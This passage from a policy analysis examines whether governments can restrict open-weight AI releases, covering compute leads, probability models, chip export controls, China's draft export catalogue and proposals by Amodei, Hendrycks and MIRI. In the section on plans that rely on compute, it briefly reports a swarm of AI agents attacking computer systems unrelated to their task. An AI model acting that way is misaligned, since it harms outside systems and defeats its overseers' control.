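If research progress depends on the number of experiments, a country with more chips should also improve its methods faster, and its lead should grow. How much the lead grows depends on how much faster its methods improve. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's effective compute, both increase their chips 2.5-fold a year, and the follower improves its methods threefold a year but can't copy the leader's.

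| Leader's methods improve | Lag at the start | Lag after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | 12 months | 15 months |
| Tenfold a year | 9 months | 18 months |

Over two years, a small advantage in research hardly changes the lag, but a large one doubles it. There is no clear sign of this yet in the measured lag of the best open weights, which grew slightly on Epoch AI's index but shrank in AISI's tests of cyber capabilities. Agents began to do more work than OpenAI's human researchers only in June 2026, so a growing lag might not be visible before 2027.

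The evidence suggests that, for a developer that wants to lead, the total stock of chips now matters more than the largest cluster. Spending on experiments, reinforcement learning and inference far exceeds the cost of any single run, and all three can use chips spread across many sites. By this measure, China's position is worse than it appeared from the count of possible Astra-sized runs, because it has enough chips for several such runs but not for the research that US developers do alongside them.

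The same changes make the task easier for a developer that only wants to publish weights half a year behind the best. It can start from a model others have released, generate attempts on whatever chips it has, and leave most of the experiments to the leaders.

Premise 6 therefore holds for controls on chip sales, as long as they cover memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic, because all these uses still need chips. It already fails for rules triggered by a single large cluster or training run, which would not have covered DeepSeek's V3, R1 and V3.2.

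## When a restriction by one state or a few can hold

Premise 7 is that the jurisdictions with enough compute will withhold their frontier weights. Only the United States and China can train a model at the scale of GPT-6 Astra on their own, and neither has a general law against publishing one. The premise is therefore currently false. It is unclear whether one or both governments could make it true, or what a restriction by only one of them would achieve.

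### Binding, delaying and moving a release

Suppose a government wants to keep some capability, such as competent help with a biological weapon, out of published weights until date H. Without a restriction, someone would first publish weights with that capability on an earlier date, T. With the restriction, the first such release comes on date R.

- If R = T, the restriction only moves the release. The same capability becomes public on the same day from a different publisher.
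- If R falls between T and H, the restriction delays the release.
- If R is H or later, the restriction is binding for the whole period.

The usefulness of a five-month delay depends on its purpose. It may give software companies enough time to repair the flaws that a new model can find, but it is far too short to develop and stockpile a vaccine.

Raschka's scores for December 2026 show what each country could have achieved alone. If the United States had banned open releases at the start of the year, Amazon could not have published Ergo, but the best downloadable model would still have been Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The ban would have mattered only if an American company had wanted to publish something better than Kimi. It would then have delayed weights that good until a Chinese developer caught up, which has recently taken three to seven months. A Chinese ban would have had a larger effect.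 The best downloadable model would have been Ergo, or perhaps a French model, and Ergo is 84 days further behind the closed frontier than Kimi is.

### The odds that nobody publishes

Let n parties be able to produce weights with the capability in question, and let each publish them within a year with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that none does is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance that each party publishes in a year | Two parties, one year | Ten parties, one year | Two parties, three years | Ten parties, three years |
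|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 49% | 3% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 5% | 90% | 60% | 74% | 21% |

The first row is the arithmetical case for keeping the number of capable parties small. But adding years has the same effect as adding parties. If two parties each have a 30 percent chance of publishing in any given year, there is only a 3 percent chance that neither publishes within five years, the same as for ten such parties in one year. Persuading parties to withhold their weights can also matter more than excluding them. A year without publication is more likely with ten parties at 5 percent each than with two at 30 percent.

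The parties in the model must be whoever decides whether to publish weights. In a country with no rule about this, each company decides for itself. If six companies each have an independent 10 percent chance of publishing, the chance of at least one release is 47 percent. An effective national law replaces those six decisions with one, which is why the number of jurisdictions matters.

The weakest assumption is that the parties choose independently. If they tend to make the same choice, for instance because an alarming incident frightens all of them, the chance that none publishes can be as high as 1 − p, or 70 percent in the first row, however many parties there are. If they tend to make opposite choices, it can fall to 1 − np or zero, whichever is larger, which is 40 percent for two parties and zero for four. Opposite choices are plausible because a developer that publishes while its competitors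 hold back gets all the users who want open weights.

The parties also differ in how likely they are to publish. Suppose nine of ten parties each have a 1 percent chance of publishing and the tenth has a 90 percent chance. The average is about 10 percent, and if all ten parties were at that average, the chance of avoiding a release would be 35 percent. The actual chance is 0.99⁹ × 0.1, or about 9 percent. If chip controls then stopped all nine cautious parties from training anything, it would rise to 10 percent. If the tenth party is certain to publish, the chance is zero whatever the others do.

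China is in roughly that position for weights a few months behind the best. Several Chinese developers published such weights in 2026, so any estimate of p based on their recent behaviour is close to 1. Reducing the number of capable countries would help a weight restriction only if China became one of the cautious ones or lost the ability to produce the weights.

### Four developers and the levers that reach them

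How much a government can do about a foreign developer depends on whose chips the developer uses and how far along the work is. The table assumes that a coalition of states wants weights withheld and controls most of the chip supply.

| Situation | Example | Lever |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign developer trains on chips it rents inside the coalition | A Chinese company in an American data centre | The host's conditions |
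| It trains at home on imported chips | Mistral in France | The supplier's conditions |
| It trains at home on its own country's chips | Meituan with LongCat-2.0 | Agreement |
| It has already published the weights | Moonshot with Kimi K3 | None |

A host state has the strongest position, because the unfinished weights are on machines in its territory. It can make the operator disconnect a customer, or allow the rental only if the customer promises not to publish the weights. That promise gives the host little protection once the developer has a copy in its own country. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 2 terabytes, and a 10-gigabit connection can send them abroad in under half an hour. An effective condition would therefore have to keep the finished weights in the data centre, where the developer could run them for its customers but not copy them. Few developers would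 accept that if they could rent elsewhere, so hosts would have to act together and impose similar terms.

A chip supplier loses most of its control on delivery. It can sell chips on condition that the buyer doesn't publish what it trains on them. Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New US Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) describes a partial precedent, the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, which claimed authority over weights trained on American chips anywhere in the world but exempted open models. The main penalty for breaking such a condition would be the loss of future chips. That is a real threat to a company like Mistral, which must keep buying chips to stay at even a tenth of the frontier. It has little force against a state that wants to make one strong release and doesn't mind falling behind afterwards, and none against buyers of smuggled chips, who accepted no conditions.

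If a country makes its own chips, the coalition can still limit production by withholding lithography machines and memory, but it can't set terms for chips already made. If the country's government has enough chips for a given model and wants its developers to publish the weights, other states can stop publication only by persuading or coercing that government.

Once weights are public, no government can recall them. A government can still forbid its own companies to use them, and the Trivium China Podcast reported in the summer of 2026 that Washington was moving to restrict the spread of Chinese open models in the United States. Such restrictions might reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers, but criminals and hostile states would keep their copies.

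Controlling compute can therefore prevent a country from producing frontier weights, or delay and weaken the ones it produces, but it cannot by itself stop a country that already has enough compute from publishing them. Even if the United States denied China every further chip, China's existing stock would be enough for several training runs the size of Astra's.

### China's proposed controls on its own models

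China has begun writing rules on sending its models abroad. Officials started closed-door talks in June 2026 that covered both open and closed models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside the country. Officials also asked companies whether to bar foreign manufacturers such as TSMC from making chips to Chinese designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

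The draft that followed on 16 October was much milder. The official text, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026), would add 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. The additions concern large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

The details come partly from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, which Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, summarises. The catalogue mentions three thresholds for large models:

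- more than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute
- more than 2 trillion parameters
- capability among the top ten in the world

Models trained on what China classes as "important data" would need a licence whatever their size, and exporting models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class, would be illegal. The list also includes AI chip design and the high-speed links inside large clusters. The draft names no models, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*).

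Its treatment of a restricted model depends on how the developer makes it available abroad, as a ministry spokesperson's published answers explain.

| What the developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use it through an app, a website or requests to its servers | Outside the controls |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's machines | Licence required |
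| Installs it on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Has already published the weights | Outside the controls |

The spokesperson said automatic licences are approved more or less on filing. So a Chinese company would need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model for one bank in Brazil, but only an automatic licence to publish the same weights for everyone. The American control on weights was odd in the same way and used the same 10²⁶ threshold.

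The exceptions also protect Chinese companies' access to foreign compute. Manufacturing chips, building data centres and doing joint research abroad would all qualify for automatic licences, so the idea of keeping Chinese designs out of TSMC's factories seems to have been dropped.

Public comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final version by early December. Since the day of the announcement, a temporary rule has required companies to register exports of the listed technologies and to judge for themselves whether it covers them. The rule has not noticeably slowed publication. According to the account that Stan cites, DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week and gained the right to release models openly and license them abroad, though neither company had confirmed this. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

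If the ministries adopt the draft as it stands, China will remain a holdout in practice. But even with automatic licences, the government would know about strong releases in advance and have a legal procedure for refusing them. It has also said that it will adjust the catalogue as technology changes. Beijing could start reviewing open releases, instead of approving them automatically, by removing one exception. That is a smaller step than Washington would need, since the United States abolished its general control on weights in November.

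### Why Chinese developers publish, and what might stop them

Open release suits Chinese developers partly because they are short of chips. A company that can't serve many foreign customers from its own data centres can let them run its model on theirs. It gains users, reputation and outside improvements without paying for inference. Open weights also let foreign firms use the model without sending their data to China, which many would refuse to do.

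The Chinese government has its own reasons to keep the country's models open. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that China's open AI strategy reinforces its industrial dominance. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson listed open-source cooperation as a purpose of the new rules, and promised easier exports to fellow members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted. Chinese models that anyone can download and adapt are also attractive to countries on Washington's licence lists.

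The draft, however, would forbid exports of AI technology that writes and mutates malicious code, and would restrict technology that helps to find software vulnerabilities. The spokesperson warned that non-state groups could use such tools against the security of China and everyone else. Strong general models, including Zhipu's openly available GLM-5.3, increasingly have these abilities. If the ministries applied the same reasoning to general models, they might refuse to allow exports of some of the best Chinese open weights.

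Developers may also keep their models closed for financial reasons. Stan mentions a report that DeepSeek raised $15 billion from Tencent and the battery maker CATL in October 2026. Investors who put in that much will want a return, and it is easier to charge for a model that competitors can't download. Alibaba has already kept some of its best models private. But a company that falls behind has the most to gain from publishing its weights.

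### Restraint at home

A coalition that asked China to stop publishing weights would first have to stop its own companies from doing so. OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon have all published weights, and so has France's Mistral. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for leading open models "founded on American values", on the grounds that the world would otherwise build on Chinese ones. The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some duties, unless the models are powerful enough to pose a systemic risk.

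The US government has shown that it can restrain a developer quickly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order covered access by any foreign person anywhere, and the law firm calls it unprecedented. Anthropic was selling a newer Fable model by September, so the order did not interrupt its business for long.

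That order concerned closed models, and a ban on publishing weights would be harder to defend. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein persuaded federal judges that requiring a license to publish encryption source code violated the right to free speech. A court might treat weights differently because they are long lists of numbers that nobody can read as text, but a publisher would sue. A new law passed by Congress could give a ban a firmer legal basis than a letter from the Commerce Department.

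The order in which states act also discourages restraint. If the United States and France restricted releases first, their developers would immediately lose users to Chinese ones, while the world could still download Chinese weights. The restriction would only have changed which country the weights came from. Each side therefore has a reason to wait for the other, even if both would prefer that nobody published.

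Domestic politics makes this harder. Rhodium Group reports that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on technology, presented the resignation of Nvidia's Jensen Huang in November as a win for Anthropic's allies and drew attention to Huang's support for open-source AI. Open weights have become a political dispute within the American industry between chip sellers and some sellers of closed models.

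### Plans that rely on control of compute

The best-known current plan is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei argues that AI now helps build its successors so effectively that developers must slow down to keep it under control, and cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. The essay proposes that companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, that companies and governments in democracies then agree on limits to the speed of progress, and that they try to coordinate with authoritarian states as far as verification allows. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

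Restricting China's access to compute is supposed to make the slowdown feasible. The essay proposed that the United States sell China neither powerful chips nor chipmaking equipment, and that it stop smuggling and remote access. Two months later, the United States restricted remote access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still combines export controls with diplomacy, and sets out principles for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

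These principles concern how companies train and test models. None of them is a general ban on open weights, but they would affect how much such a ban achieves. By the earlier calculation, a Chinese rival would catch up within about 14 months if American developers stopped completely, and within two and a half years if they only stopped buying chips. A slowdown of "a year or two" might therefore use up the whole lead unless China slowed down as well. As the lead shrinks, Chinese open weights come closer to the best American models, and an American rule against publishing weights achieves less.

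In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, expect that a state's bid for AI dominance would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals would start with cyberattacks and, in the extreme, could strike data centres. They call this deterrent mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also propose that states keep AI chips and dangerous weights away from terrorists and rogue states. Governments would track chips much as they track fissile material, and developers would guard weights against theft.

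Under the proposal, the United States and China share an interest in controlling weights because terrorists could use them to harm either country. Deterrence by sabotage is less suited to open releases. A rival can see and threaten a gigawatt data centre, but a model half a year behind the frontier does not need one. Publishing the model is also not a bid for dominance, since everyone gets the same file, and a threat to bomb a data centre over an open release would be hard to believe.

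Some draft treaties would limit training itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, published one in November 2025 that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP, and require monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 H100s. A 2023 plan by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis would give an international consortium the exclusive right to develop advanced AI.

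Such a cap would leave developers with no new frontier weights to publish. An unregistered cluster of sixteen H100s at 40 percent utilisation performs about 2×10²³ operations in a year, so it would need five years to reach the training cap. The treaty also limits post-training because strong weights are already public. The reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1-Zero took about 1.2×10²³ FLOP, just over the post-training limit. Training V3 itself took more than three times the training cap. The treaty would require every major developer to stop training at the scale it did in 2024, and neither government has shown any sign of accepting a restriction nearly that strict.

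Chip concentration helps each of these plans in a different way. Amodei wants to use it to keep a lead over China. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to use it mainly against weaker actors, and under the treaty it would be used to locate the chips. Only the treaty would bind the state that controls the supply as tightly as everyone else.

### What the excluded would do

Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's Commerce Ministry took Amodei's September essay as further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". The state-run Global Times quoted Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, who objected that Amodei asks for China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. This commercial interest gives Chinese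 officials an easy reason to dismiss the proposal, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Bauschard finds the case for that advantage more asserted than demonstrated. Writers who favour a large lead usually reply that a rival far behind has more reason to negotiate. But such a rival also has more reason to take drastic action before the gap widens, and there is little evidence about which effect is stronger.

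China could retaliate against chip controls with very little effort by publishing all the weights its developers produce, which would cost American companies revenue and undermine any American restriction on weights. Chip controls may therefore reduce the number of parties able to release weights while making a remaining party more likely to do so. Suppose ten parties each have a 30 percent chance of publishing in a given year, and the controls cut the number to two but raise the remaining rival's chance to 90 percent. The chance of a year without a release is then 0.7 × 0.1, or 7 percent. That is better than the 3 percent with ten parties but far below the 49 percent with two parties if the rival's chance had stayed at 30 percent.

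Within the United States, the main objection concerns who would hold power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and was preparing to sell shares to the public when the essay appeared. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself. A weight restriction would make this problem worse, because the best models would stay with a handful of companies and the governments able to give them orders. Embedded evaluators can report whether a company follows its safety rules, but they can't make it accountable to the people who depend on its models for how it uses its power.

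Countries without frontier developers have a more practical worry. The June order to Anthropic showed that the US government can cut off foreign access to a closed model by letter. A hospital in Nairobi that runs a downloaded model doesn't face that risk. For Kenya, supporting a ban on open weights would mean trading models that its institutions control for services that another country can withdraw. Outside researchers would also lose access to the weights.

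How much a country's refusal to join a coalition matters depends on what it controls. Kenya's refusal would not enable any additional country to train a frontier model. But a coalition can't deny chips or chipmaking machines without the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, and Malaysia matters because it hosts data centers. None of these four gains much commercially if American weights are withheld, so a coalition would have to offer them something, such as guaranteed access to closed models, a share of the chips, or protection against the loss of Chinese trade. France would have to give up open weights, its own developer's main selling point. China is offering the same countries open models for free.

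### What Washington and Beijing could agree on

With only two countries able to train at the largest scale, an agreement between them would make a release of weights much less likely. In the simple model, cutting each country's yearly probability of publishing from 30 percent to 5 percent would raise the chance of a year without a release from 49 percent to 90 percent. Scarce compute helps a weight restriction most in this case, because only two governments have to agree.

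PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that China and the United States have made progress in their dialogue on AI safety and on a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. That mechanism would not restrict the release of weights, but an agreement to do so could begin with procedures that already exist or nearly do. China could replace automatic licences with a review for models above a set level of dangerous capability. The United States would need a new law requiring a similar review. Neither country would have to disclose how its models work or admit inspectors to its data centres, as it would under a cap on training.

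A capability threshold would work better than China's draft thresholds. LongCat-2.0 has fewer than 2 trillion parameters and took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so it would fall within both numerical limits, and a more efficient successor could be dangerous and still fall within them. The top-ten test could also miss dangerous models, because a model drops out of the top ten once enough better ones appear.

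The two countries would also have to decide what to do about third parties. The lower the dangerous level of capability turns out to be, the more countries an agreement between the two would leave out. If they set a shared threshold at the level of Astra, they would have only themselves to restrain. A threshold at a tenth of that scale would also involve France and perhaps Germany and Saudi Arabia, and one at the level of DeepSeek-V3 would involve any country with a few thousand chips and good engineers.

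A breach would be easy to detect, which is unusual in arms control, because anyone could see that the weights had been published. But it could not be reversed, so the agreement would depend on what each side expected to lose afterwards. The United States could threaten to cut off chips and access to its models only if it had not already done both. A government might also arrange a release and blame thieves or a disloyal employee, and the other side could take months to establish the truth. Each state would therefore have to accept responsibility for any restricted weights that leaked from its territory, whoever published them.
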